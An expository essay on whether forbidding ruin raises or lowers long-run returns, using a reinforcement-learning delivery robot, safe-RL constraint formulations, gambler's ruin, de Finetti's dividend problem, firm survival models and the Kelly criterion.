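# When forbidding ruin raises an agent's long-run returns, and when it lowers them

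## What a survival constraint is, and why it cannot raise the best achievable return

A survival constraint is a rule that bars a person, firm or program from any course of action that could end its ability to act or earn. A gambler who never stakes the whole bankroll follows one, and so does an insurer that holds enough capital to outlast a bad year. Engineers write such rules into software in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The usual defence of these rules is that ruin is bad in itself and worth some money to avoid. A bolder claim is that an agent that avoids ruin ends up with more, because it goes on earning. Taken literally, this conflicts with elementary mathematics, because removing options cannot raise the best achievable return. Whether the claim can still be true depends on what "more"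 means and on how well the agent chooses without the rule.

### One robot, two routes

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step on the way. It can go straight through a crowd in 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or go round the crowd in 20 steps. A completed delivery brings 90 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. Including the trips that end in destruction lowers the direct route's average only to about 89.

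The robot is an agent, something that repeatedly chooses actions and receives rewards. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, such as "always go through the crowd" or "go through the crowd except on Saturdays". Its return is the reward it accumulates, here points. Ruin is a state the agent cannot leave and in which it earns nothing more, which for the robot means being destroyed.

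*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes states that are not yet failures but from which every path leads to one. For example, no policy can save an undamaged robot on a railway crossing if its battery is too low to get it off. The paper uses the term viability kernel for the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A survival constraint has to keep the agent inside that set, because once the agent has left it, a rule that forbids only the final step into failure can't be obeyed.

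### What "long run" can mean

The simplest measure of return is the expected total reward over a fixed horizon, which is the sum of rewards averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Over an endless horizon, this total may be infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, review two standard ways to avoid this problem. One is the discounted total, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The other is the average reward per step, which is the limit of the expected total divided by the number of steps as that number goes to infinity.

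Dewanto and Gallagher show that the discounted total equals the plain expected total of an agent that faces a constant chance, 1 − γ, of being stopped by some outside event at each step. For example, a factor of 0.9 per trip describes a robot whose owner scraps it with probability 10% after each trip, whatever the robot does. Dewanto and Gallagher add that reading discounting this way may be inaccurate where the chance of stopping depends on the agent's actions, as it does with ruin.

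All of these average over outcomes, and such an average may not match what any one agent experiences. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, propose judging a gamble by its time-average growth rate, the rate at which one agent's wealth grows over a single long run. This is the limit of (1/T) · ln(W_T / W_0) as the number of rounds T grows, where W is wealth. This rate can differ from the growth rate of expected wealth when gains and losses compound. If a coin toss either adds 50% to wealth or removes 40%, expected wealth grows by 5% a toss, while wealth in a typical run shrinks by about 5% a toss. A process is ergodic when the average over many runs equals the average over one long run, so wealth in this game is not ergodic. Switching to the average per step does not help here because, as Baumann and colleagues observe, that criterion still takes an expected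 value, and an agent following it would stake everything.

The last measure is the median outcome, the level that half of all runs reach or exceed. Ethier (2004) shows that in repeated proportional betting, the rule that maximises long-run growth also maximises the median fortune.

The robot example shows how much depends on the choice. The figures below follow from its numbers, counting by trips.

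| Yardstick | Always direct | Always safe | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, 20 trips | 1,622 | 1,600 | Direct |
| Expected total, 50 trips | 3,519 | 4,000 | Safe |
| Median total, 50 trips | 4,500 | 4,000 | Direct |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 per trip | 817 | 800 | Direct |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 per trip | 4,477 | 8,000 | Safe |
| Average per trip, endless horizon | 0 | 80 | Safe |
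| Growth along one endless run, points per trip | 0 | 80 | Safe |

The 50-trip rows show that the median is not always a cautious measure. A robot that always goes through the crowd has a 60.5% chance of surviving all 50 trips, so the median score is the full 4,500 points even though 39.5% of such robots are destroyed. Ethier's result that growth and the median agree holds for a particular kind of betting and does not carry over to a small chance of sudden destruction.

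The endless average, by contrast, can change sharply in response to a tiny risk. Suppose the robot picks the direct route at random on one trip in a thousand. Its risk per trip is then one in 100,000, which hardly matters over any working life, but destruction is certain eventually, so the average per trip drops from 80 to 0. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes more generally that a small change in policy can change the average reward drastically.

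How long the direct route stays ahead also depends on whether the owner counts trips or time steps. Its expected total leads the safe route's for 22 trips if the owner counts trips. But the direct route takes half as long, so if the owner counts time steps, it leads for about 1,900 steps, enough time for 95 trips by the safe route.

### Four ways to handle ruin

A hard constraint is a rule that the agent may not break for any amount of reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as removing the forbidden actions from the set the agent may choose from in each state. When actions have certain outcomes, the constraint also removes any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and this repeats until there are no more actions to remove. For the robot, this rules out the direct route and every policy that ever uses it. When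 outcomes are random, the constraint requires the probability of ruin to be exactly zero, which can be too strict. If a van might hit the robot on the safe route once in a million trips, the robot can satisfy the constraint only by staying in the depot.

A bound on the probability of ruin avoids this. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, formalize it as a joint chance constraint, which requires that the probability of the agent entering an unsafe state at any step up to the horizon not exceed a threshold ξ. If ξ is 5%, the robot can plan at most five trips through the crowd in its lifetime, because five trips carry a 4.9% risk (1 − 0.99^5) and six carry 5.9%. The bound is hard to compute with because it covers the agent's whole life, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

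Much of the research instead uses a budget on average cost. The designer attaches a cost to bad states or actions and admits every policy whose expected total cost stays under a threshold. This is called a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states, where the next state depends only on the present one and the action. If the cost is 1 at the moment of ruin and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of ruin, so the budget is equivalent to a bound on that probability. The two can differ when harm can recur. A budget of one scratch per run, on average, admits a policy that collects a hundred scratches in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to set the costs so that staying within budget guarantees a probability bound (exactly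 so without discounting), but some policies that respect the bound still break the budget.

A discounted budget can permit a policy that leads to certain ruin, because destruction far in the future adds almost nothing to the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the robot that always goes through the crowd has an expected discounted cost of about 9.2%, so it stays within a 10% budget even though it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

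Finally, the designer can leave every policy open and subtract a penalty from the reward when the robot is destroyed. For the robot with discount factor 0.9, the safe route scores higher than the direct route only if the penalty exceeds 190 points. If quick delivery then earns ten extra points from customers, the break-even penalty rises to 1,180. A robot with a penalty of 200 would go back to taking the direct route through the crowd, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

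How close a penalty comes to a constraint depends on how much risk the designer tolerates. For a designer who tolerates none, Massiani and colleagues prove that in systems with deterministic dynamics some finite penalty always suffices, and larger ones do no harm, provided that an agent that can no longer avoid failure fails within a bounded time. The required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio between the time failure takes and the agent's own horizon, so it can be enormous for a short-sighted agent. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds a weaker guarantee for agents whose training rewards them for keeping their behaviour somewhat random. A large enough penalty makes these agents safe only to within a small tolerance.

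If the designer tolerates some risk, a penalty can fail to single out the policy the designer wants. Suppose the owner wants the robot to go through the crowd on one trip in five. With a penalty below 190 points it always goes through the crowd, with a penalty above 190 it never does, and at exactly 190 its two routes tie, as does every random mixture of them. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the name "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right penalty must recover the constrained solution. The best policy under a budget may have to be random, whereas a Markov decision process with a single reward always has a deterministic best policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives examples of constrained problems that violate independence and continuity, two axioms from the theory of rational choice that a goal must satisfy before a single reward can express it.

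Penalties also face a practical objection. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a constraint sets a level outsiders can check, while a penalty sets only a rate of exchange. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement, as raising a permitted risk level would, but it can pass for routine tuning. They limit the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may be the better tool for softer preferences.

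Of these four, only the hard constraint and the probability bound are survival constraints in the strict sense. A cost budget can serve as one if the designer sets the costs carefully. A penalty changes what the agent maximises but doesn't remove any policies.

### The smaller-set argument

Let Π be the set of all policies and Π_safe the subset that satisfies the constraint. Let J be any measure that gives each policy π a score J(π). Assume for simplicity that both sets contain a best policy.

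1. Every policy π in Π_safe is also in Π, so J(π) ≤ max J over Π.
2. This holds for the best policy in Π_safe too, so max J over Π_safe ≤ max J over Π.

The proof holds whether J measures the expected total, the discounted total, the average per step, the growth rate or the median, so redefining "long run" does not change the result. At best, the constraint leaves the best achievable return unchanged, which happens when a best policy was already safe. For example, if the owner judges the robot by its average per step over an endless run, closing the direct route loses nothing, because a robot that maximized that average would never have taken it. When the constraint rules out every best policy, it lowers the best achievable return. Wachi and colleagues remark that formulations demanding safety with probability one usually give lower reward because they are stricter.

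The proof assumes that both sides of the inequality use the same measure of return, that the agent finds the maximum both with and without the constraint, and that the constraint does not change the environment, meaning the rewards and the probability of each outcome. A constraint can raise the return an agent actually gets in the four ways below, each of which violates one of these assumptions.

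1. **The agent optimised a different yardstick from the one its owner judges it by.** A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 goes through the crowd. An owner who counts the expected total over 100 trips gets 5,649 points from it, and would get 8,000 by forbidding the direct route. The same owner could also have corrected the discount factor, in which case the prohibition would have added nothing.

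2. **The agent falls short of its own optimum.** Maximising over a large set is hard, and an agent with a poor model of the world may pick a policy that only looks good. The best evidence that a smaller choice can then help comes from planning horizons. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines planners that learn a model of a randomly generated problem from between 5 and 50 short trajectories. A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies that such a planner could ever select, and intermediate horizons gave the best real results, with the ideal horizon lengthening as the data grew. *POMRL* (2022) builds on the same finding, which it traces to Jiang and colleagues (2015). The finding supports restriction in general and says little for survival constraints in particular. A shorter horizon is also what sends the robot into the crowd.

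3. **The constraint carries knowledge the agent lacks.** After 50 trips through the crowd without incident, a robot has learned very little about the danger, since a 1% risk produces such a record 61% of the time. Someone who has lost robots there can put that experience into a rule. Wachi and colleagues mention constraints in formal logic as a useful way to bring human knowledge into reinforcement learning. If the designer could simply give the robot the correct probability, and the robot used it well, the rule would again be superfluous.

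4. **Other parties treat a constrained agent differently.** A lender may charge less when a borrower cannot gamble the loan away, and a town may open its pavements only to robots that are unable to enter a crowd. The constrained agent then faces a better environment than the unconstrained one, so the two maxima no longer belong to the same problem. Here even an agent with the right yardstick, full knowledge and perfect calculation can gain from the rule, because merely choosing the safe route each day would not persuade anyone that it will do so tomorrow.

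## Ruin as the end of all income: when avoiding it pays and when it does not

A ruined agent loses everything it would have earned afterwards, so the same risk matters more to an agent with more future earnings ahead of it. Each trip through the crowd loses the delivery robot, on average, 1% of its remaining earnings. The trip also earns 9.1 points more on average than a safe one and finishes 10 steps sooner, which is worth another 40 points because the robot can earn 80 points every 20 steps. The risky trip is the better choice as long as the robot would earn less than about 4,910 points over the rest of its working life.

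### How far ahead the robot has to look

A robot that always goes through the crowd completes 99 deliveries on average before the trip that destroys it. At 90 points each, its expected total can never exceed 8,910 points. The safe route adds 4 points per step without limit. At step 1,900, the crossover already mentioned, the safe route has earned 7,600 points and the direct route an expected 7,590. The direct route is ahead again for a few steps around 1,910, but the safe route stays ahead from step 1,920 on.

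| Steps available | Always direct | Always safe | Best plan | Chance that the always-direct robot still runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,622 | 800 | 1,622 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 5,649 | 4,000 | 5,723 | 37% |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 9,323 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 8,473 | 12,000 | 13,723 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 8,910 | 40,000 | 41,723 | under 0.01% |

At the longer horizons, the best plan takes the safe route until fewer than 820 steps remain and then the direct route through the crowd, because a robot close to retirement has few future points to lose. Permanently banning the direct route lowers the owner's total by about 1,720 points at each of these horizons, which is 18% of the best total at 1,900 steps and 4% at 10,000.

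Discounting gives a similar picture without a fixed end date. If points count on delivery and γ is the discount factor per step, the two routes tie when

89.1 γ¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99 γ¹⁰) = 80 γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰),

which happens at γ ≈ 0.9992. On Dewanto and Gallagher's reading of discounting as a constant chance of being stopped from outside, this is a robot that expects about 1,240 more steps of work. Above 0.9992 it takes the safe route on every trip. A factor of 0.99, a common default in reinforcement-learning software, sends it into the crowd, and so does 0.999. (Counted by trips instead of steps, the threshold is only 0.919, because that count gives the direct route no credit for its speed.)

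So a robot that maximises expected value and is patient enough takes the safe route without a ban, and adding one does not reduce its earnings. The ban raises long-run earnings only for a robot that doesn't plan far enough ahead. Its owner could lengthen its planning horizon instead, but a robot with a poor model of the world may plan better with a short horizon, as the planners with little data did. It would then need a rule about crowds to make up for the short horizon.

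### Whether expected value is to blame

Baumann and colleagues open with the robot in a paper arguing that expected value is a poor objective when rewards are non-ergodic. They make a narrower claim about the robot itself, that it shows how "short-term averages" can mislead. The calculation supports this, since 89 and 80 are averages over a single trip. The objective they take from the textbooks is the expected total over a fixed horizon, and with enough steps the safe route has the higher expected total. They leave open how to treat discounting.

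If each trip counts as one step of the process, the direct route fails Baumann and colleagues' strict definition of ergodicity but meets their weaker one. The strict definition requires the average over many robots to match the average over one endless run at every point in time, including the first trip. A fleet averages 89 points on its first trip, while any single robot averages zero over an endless run. The weaker definition compares the two averages only after a long time, when nearly the whole fleet is scrap and its average is also zero. The direct route even meets the conditions of their theorem for the weaker kind of ergodicity, although they list states beyond recovery, such as the robot's destruction, among the things that break ergodicity.

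In the compounding coin toss described earlier, by contrast, a longer horizon only strengthens the expected-value case for staking everything. People disagree about whether expected value is the wrong standard there. The robot example has little bearing on that dispute, because someone who trusts expected value completely can agree that the robot should go round the crowd.

### When both routes carry a risk

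Suppose the longer route also destroys the robot, with probability s per trip. Forbidding all risk would keep the robot in the depot, so the owner has to compare the risks of the two routes. With no time limit and no discounting, the direct route is worth 8,910 points and the longer route 80(1 − s)/s. They tie at s = 80/8,990, or 0.89%. The longer route needs to be only slightly safer per trip to match the direct one, because 111 deliveries at 80 points earn about as much as 99 at 90.

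This break-even point ignores discounting, which counts against the longer route because it is slower. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per step, the break-even point falls to 0.78%, and with 0.9995 it falls to 0.34%. At 0.9992, the longer route has to be perfectly safe to match the shorter one.

The comparison also depends on where the robot works. Baumann and colleagues imagine that it might go to a small town or a big city, with a different chance of destruction in each. If the longer route carries a 0.5% risk in both places, it is worth 15,920 points. In a city where the crowd destroys 1% of robots per trip, a ban on the direct route raises the total from 8,910 to 15,920. In a town where the crowd destroys only 0.3%, the same ban lowers the total by almost half, from 29,910 to 15,920.

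A limit on the probability of ruin over the robot's whole life sharply reduces its expected earnings. On a longer route with a risk of only 0.1% per trip, a robot that keeps going until something hits it can expect to earn 79,920 points. If the owner insists that the lifetime probability of ruin stay below 5%, the robot must retire after 51 trips, with about 3,980 expected points. Expected earnings on this route rise in proportion to the probability of ruin, so a robot allowed only a 5% chance of ruin can collect only 5% of the earnings. A limit per trip or per year would not have this effect. When all work carries some danger, a lifetime limit on ruin also limits how much work the agent can do.

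All of this assumes that destruction is final. If the owner can replace the robot at once, destruction becomes an ordinary expense, and the direct route is better whenever a replacement costs less than 4,910 points, the same figure as before.

### Gambler's ruin and bold play

The robot faces the same risk on every trip, whatever it has earned so far, but for a gambler or a company the risk of ruin usually depends on reserves. The oldest model of this is gambler's ruin, which Pascal, Fermat and Huygens discussed in the 1650s. A gambler bets one unit at a time, wins each bet with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and goes broke on reaching zero. Against an opponent with unlimited funds, ruin is certain if p is one half or less. If p is higher, a gambler who starts with n units goes broke with probability (q/p)ⁿ. With p = 0.7, that probability is 18.4% for a gambler who starts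 with two units and 1.4% for one who starts with five.

An agent with favourable odds can therefore survive indefinitely, and is likely to if it has enough reserves. A cautious rule has a different effect when the odds are unfavourable. Suppose a gambler at an American roulette table has $500, needs $1,000 and has no use for anything less. A bet on red wins with probability p = 18/38 and loses with probability q = 20/38. If each stake is one unit, the chance of reaching N units before zero, starting from n, is (1 − (q/p)ⁿ) / (1 − (q/p)ᴺ), which gives the following results.

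| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching $1,000 on red | Chance if each bet won 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| $50 | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| $10 | 0.5% | 98.2% |

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the general result in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). When every bet is unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. A bold player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The casino keeps about 5.3% of every dollar staked on average, and a gambler who makes small bets stakes far more in total before reaching the target or going broke. A rule against ever staking the whole bankroll would make this gambler play longer and be less likely to reach the target. In the right-hand column, where the odds favour the player, the same rule helps a great deal.

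Bold play makes sense only for a gambler who must have the target sum. A gambler who values every dollar equally should not play at all, and a survival constraint would lead to the same choice. All-or-nothing targets also occur outside casinos. A firm that can pay a debt due on Friday only by gambling is in much the same position, except that its lenders share the loss.

### De Finetti's dividend problem

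So far survival has conflicted with earnings because the horizon was short, every route was dangerous or the odds were bad. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti described a case with good odds and an endless horizon in which the policy that earns most still ends in ruin. According to *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance* (Albrecher and Thonhauser, 2009), he was responding to a problem in how actuaries judged insurers. They had mainly studied the probability of ruin, but in the standard model the surplus of an insurer that escapes ruin grows without limit, which doesn't happen in real companies. De Finetti proposed judging an insurer by the expected discounted sum of the dividends it pays its owners until ruin.

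De Finetti's model is gambler's ruin with favourable odds, except that the owners can withdraw money. Each period the surplus rises by one unit with probability p or falls by one with probability q, and the company fails when the surplus drops below zero. De Finetti showed that the best policy is a barrier: the company pays out any surplus above some level K and nothing otherwise. Since the surplus can then never exceed K, a run of losses long enough to ruin the company is certain to come eventually.

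Hipp (2020), in *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models*, gives a short way to find K. Let r be the discount factor per period, and define a function w by w(−1) = 0, w(0) = 1 and

w(s) = r [p w(s + 1) + q w(s − 1)].

The ratio w(s)/w(b) is the present value of one unit that the owners receive when the surplus first climbs from s to b, unless ruin comes first. A company at barrier b pays out its next unit when its surplus reaches b + 1, which returns the surplus to b. Its value D therefore satisfies D = (1 + D) · w(b)/w(b + 1), so D = w(b)/(w(b + 1) − w(b)). A company that starts at a surplus s below the barrier is worth w(s)/(w(b + 1) − w(b)), so the best barrier minimizes the denominator.

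With p = 0.7 and an interest rate of 3% per period, the best barrier is 4, and a company that starts there is worth 13.10. Ruin is certain, but the same model implies that it takes 286 periods on average, and at 3% interest a unit paid that far ahead is worth almost nothing today. A company that never pays a dividend has only a 1.4% chance of ruin, but its owners receive nothing.

Hipp also calculates how much value the owners give up if a supervisor caps the probability of ruin. For the company that starts at 4, a cap of 20% lowers the value from 13.10 to 12.82, about 2%. The company meets the cap by raising the barrier over time. One of Hipp's policies pays out a unit 13 times at a surplus of 4, then 19 times at 5, then 13 times at 6, and so on. The early dividends, which contribute most to the value, hardly change.

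A company with thin reserves gives up far more to meet the same limit on its chance of ruin. With a starting surplus of 1, it has an 18.4% chance of ruin even if it never pays a dividend, so a cap of 20% leaves little room for dividends. In the table below, the values without a cap follow from the formula above, and those with a cap are the best that Hipp found.

| Interest per period | No cap | Ruin capped at 20% | Ruin capped at 18.5% |
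|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.93 | 12.72 | 11.10 |
| 3% | 9.23 | 7.80 | 6.38 |
| 5% | 5.68 | 4.06 | 2.94 |
| 7% | 4.33 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

The loss ranges from 9% in the mildest case to 61% in the harshest. It grows with the interest rate because the cap mostly forces a company to postpone its dividends, and postponement hurts impatient owners most. De Finetti's result is a counterexample to the claim that avoiding ruin pays, but it matters less for a well-funded company, which can greatly reduce its chance of ruin at little cost.

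Loeffen (2008), in *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem*, extends the barrier result to a considerably larger class of random processes, but notes an example by Azcue and Muler in which a barrier is not best. In the classical insurance model with claims of any size, the best policy may divide the possible surpluses into several bands and pay out in some of them. Hipp points out that these policies also keep the surplus bounded, so they too end in certain ruin. Albrecher, Hartinger and Thonhauser (2007) call certain ruin a considerable disadvantage of barriers, and actuaries have tried several remedies.

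One remedy is to require the company to survive longer, but not forever. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) sets a minimum for the company's expected discounted lifetime, in a model with exponentially distributed claims. If the original barrier already meets the minimum, it remains optimal. Otherwise the best policy is the barrier the owners would choose if they also received a certain fixed income for as long as the company survived. A reward for survival can therefore reproduce this constraint exactly, unlike the robot's penalty for occasional trips through the crowd.

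Another remedy lets shareholders put money back in. Albrecher and Thonhauser report that if putting in a unit of money costs shareholders somewhat more than a unit of dividends is worth to them, the best policy in the classical insurance model is again a barrier, and shareholders add money only when the surplus would otherwise be negative. Because they cover any shortfall, the company never has to close, much as deliveries never have to stop when a lost robot can be replaced.

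### Firms that maximise profit and fail

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) nearly reverses a common assumption among economists that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximise profit, an argument associated with Milton Friedman and Armen Alchian. In its model, which is close to de Finetti's, a firm's earnings fluctuate around a positive average, it can pay money out at any time, and it fails when its capital reaches zero. Profit means the expected discounted sum of payouts rather than of earnings, because a firm that maximised discounted earnings would never pay its investors anything.

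When a firm has little capital, a dollar kept in the firm is worth more than a dollar to its owners because it helps the firm avoid ruin. This extra value shrinks as capital grows and disappears at some level b*. The profit-maximising firm pays out everything above b*, so it is certain to fail eventually, and its expected time to failure is finite. A firm that instead pays out at a steady rate w, below its average earnings m, survives forever with probability 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/v), where y is its starting capital and v is the variance of its earnings per unit of time.

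For example, if a firm's earnings average 1 a year with variance 4 and the interest rate is 5%, the best barrier is about 8.4. The table compares three policies for a firm that starts with that much capital.

| Policy | Value to owners | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at 8.4 | 20.0 | 0% (fails after 121 years on average) |
| Steady payout of 0.9 a year | 14.2 | 34% |
| Steady payout of 0.5 a year | 9.4 | 88% |

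Steady payouts are a crude way to survive, and Hipp's rising barriers suggest that a more refined policy would lose much less. But some loss is unavoidable in this model, because the barrier is the best policy.

Dutta and Radner also let the profit-maximising firm choose among risky projects with different averages and variances. Close to bankruptcy, it picks the project with the highest ratio of average to variance, as if it cared only about survival. At the barrier, it picks the project with the highest average, regardless of variance. A survival rule that applied only when capital was low would therefore require roughly what this firm already does. Survival and profit conflict instead over how much money to leave in the business when it is doing well.

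These firms need investors. Dutta and Radner show that if potential firms differ enough in productivity, a highly productive one can offer investors the going rate of return without maximising profit. Some cautious firms therefore get funding, and some of those last forever, while every profit maximiser eventually fails. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profit, even if new firms keep arriving.

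In this model, the owners of failed firms did better than the owners of surviving ones, because they kept the dividends they had already taken out. Someone who surveyed only firms that had lasted a century would find cautious payout policies everywhere and might wrongly conclude that caution had made the owners rich.

The result depends on decreasing returns, meaning that extra capital eventually adds less to earnings than the interest rate. Dutta and Radner need this assumption because with constant or increasing returns the maximum profit would be either infinite or zero. It excludes firms that can keep reinvesting their profits without their rate of return falling, and survival would presumably be most valuable to those firms.

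### What people do in the laboratory

The mathematics does not show whether people take too much risk of ruin or too little. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, put volunteers in charge of something very like de Finetti's company. Each had a cash account that moved up or down at random several times a second, slightly more often up. At the start of each period, participants set a ceiling and received any cash above it as earnings. If the account fell to zero, it stayed there for the rest of the period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash left in the account was lost. Participants played dozens of periods, and their pay depended only on what they had withdrawn.

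Oprea compared two sets of odds. A ceiling of 7 maximised expected earnings under both, but the account had a high survival rate at that ceiling under only one. Under that set, participants moved decisively towards the best ceiling. Under the other, they kept setting the ceiling too high and hoarding cash, which helped the account survive but lowered their earnings.

Oprea attributes the hoarding to a widespread bias towards survival, which persisted when the experiment varied the feedback, the odds and the framing. Ordinary risk aversion would have had the opposite effect. Oprea shows in the paper's supplement that cash left in the account was exposed to both bad luck and the random end of the period, whereas withdrawn cash was safe. A very risk-averse participant should therefore have withdrawn everything immediately and accepted certain bankruptcy. The typical participant could have lowered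 the ceiling to 7 and had higher expected earnings with less variation. When survival and profit conflicted, setting the ceiling too low would also have reduced earnings only slightly, yet hardly anyone's average ceiling was below the best level.

A survival constraint would not have helped these people, who were already giving up money to stay in business. The robot with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the opposite mistake, and a constraint corrects it. The finding may not apply to real firms, because bankruptcy in the experiment lasted only until the next period began. People who have learned elsewhere that ruin is permanent, and sensibly avoid it, may do the same in a game where avoiding it lowers their earnings.

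## Compounding losses, Kelly betting and limits on stakes

De Finetti's insurer gained or lost one unit at a time, however much capital it held. But when an agent reinvests everything it has, each loss also shrinks the sum on which it earns later. Such an agent can do very badly without a single disastrous loss, even if every bet it takes is in its favour.

In a variant of Peters and Gell-Mann's coin toss, a gambler may stake any share f of current wealth on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails.

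### Betting everything on a favourable coin

Suppose the gambler starts with $1,000 and stakes everything each time. After two tosses there are four equally likely results: $2,250 after two heads, $360 after two tails, and $900 after one of each, in either order. The average is $1,102.50, a gain of exactly 5% a toss, but three of the four results are losses. Over many tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth in a typical run shrinks by about 5% a toss.

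After 100 tosses, average wealth is about $131,500 and median wealth is $5.15. About 86% of gamblers have less than they started with. More than half of the average comes from gamblers who toss at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000.

None of these gamblers ever reaches zero, because they lose at most 40% of their wealth on a toss. Forbidding only bets that could lose everything would therefore change nothing in this game. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, uses a broader definition that covers such cases, in which a gambler is ruined if wealth becomes almost certain to lie below any positive amount, however small. If there is a minimum bet, this leads to ruin in the ordinary sense. With a minimum of one cent, the typical gambler is down to the last cent after about 220 tosses.

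The damage comes from reinvesting, which makes gains and losses multiply. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) contrasts playing the game many times in sequence with playing many games side by side. In side-by-side games, gains and losses add up instead. Someone who splits $1,000 into $1 stakes on a thousand separate coins, all tossed at once, gains $50 on average and has well under one chance in a thousand of losing money. The paper points out that whether a single toss is worth taking depends on further assumptions about how wealth develops from one bet to the next.

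### The stake that grows fastest

A gambler who always stakes the share f multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f on heads and by 1 − 0.4f on tails. The time-average growth rate is the average of the two logarithms:

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

The last bracket is largest where 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, which gives f = 0.25. This is the Kelly fraction, the share of wealth to stake to maximise growth. At that stake, heads multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one of each leaves the gambler 1.25% richer, a growth rate of 0.62% a toss. Growth falls to zero at f = 0.5, where a gain of 25% and a loss of 20% cancel, and at any higher stake wealth shrinks towards zero.

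In Thorp's general formula, if a bet gains b per unit staked with probability p and loses a per unit staked with probability q, the Kelly fraction is (bp − aq)/(ab). For this coin, that is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25 again.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and would bet everything if allowed. Someone caps the stakes, so the gambler always bets the maximum.

| Cap on the stake | Growth per toss | Median after 100 tosses | Average after 100 tosses |
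|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.27% | $5 | $131,500 |
| 0.75 | −1.91% | $148 | $39,700 |
| 0.50 | 0 | $1,000 | $11,800 |
| 0.40 | 0.40% | $1,489 | $7,245 |
| 0.25 | 0.62% | $1,861 | $3,463 |
| 0.10 | 0.40% | $1,489 | $1,647 |
| 0.05 | 0.22% | $1,252 | $1,284 |
| 0 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Tightening the cap raises growth until the cap reaches 0.25, and tightening it further lowers growth. A cap of 0.10 produces exactly the same growth as a cap of 0.40.

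Average wealth falls with each row of the table. For a gambler who would otherwise bet everything to maximise expected wealth, a cap of 0.25 reduces expected wealth by 97% after 100 tosses. The cap improves results only if they are judged by growth or by median wealth. Whether growth is the right measure is a separate dispute, and the economist Paul Samuelson was the best-known opponent of using it.

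A gambler who stakes 0.25 gains nothing from any cap. The cap of 0.10 raises the all-in gambler's growth from −5.27% to 0.40% a toss, but lowers the growth of a gambler staking 0.25 from 0.62% to the same 0.40%. As a rule of thumb, a cap at c times the Kelly fraction removes (1 − c)² of a growth-maximising gambler's growth, which is a quarter for a cap at half the Kelly fraction and 64% for a cap at a fifth.

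### What Kelly and Breiman proved

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956), a communication researcher at Bell Labs, imagines a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire and can still bet on them at even money. The wire reports each result correctly with probability q and wrongly with probability p. A gambler who bets everything each time has an expected fortune of (2q)ᴺ times the original after N bets, but is certain to go broke eventually. Long-run growth is highest when the gambler stakes a fraction q − p of the current fortune on each bet. With logarithms to base two, the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20% of the fortune on each bet, and will typically double it about every 34 bets.

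The argument for maximising growth does not depend on how much the gambler values money. Final wealth is the starting sum multiplied by one factor per bet, so its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average term in that sum approaches its expected value. If two gamblers each bet a different fixed fraction of their wealth, the one betting the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead. Kelly noted that a gambler whose wife allowed him a dollar a week to bet, but did not let him reinvest his winnings, should maximise expected value instead, because his winnings would not compound.

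Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet in a fixed way. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, proved that varying the bets, such as by staking more after a loss or playing safe when ahead, gives a rival no long-run advantage. The ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. If the rival's strategy does not become close to Kelly's, the ratio goes to zero.

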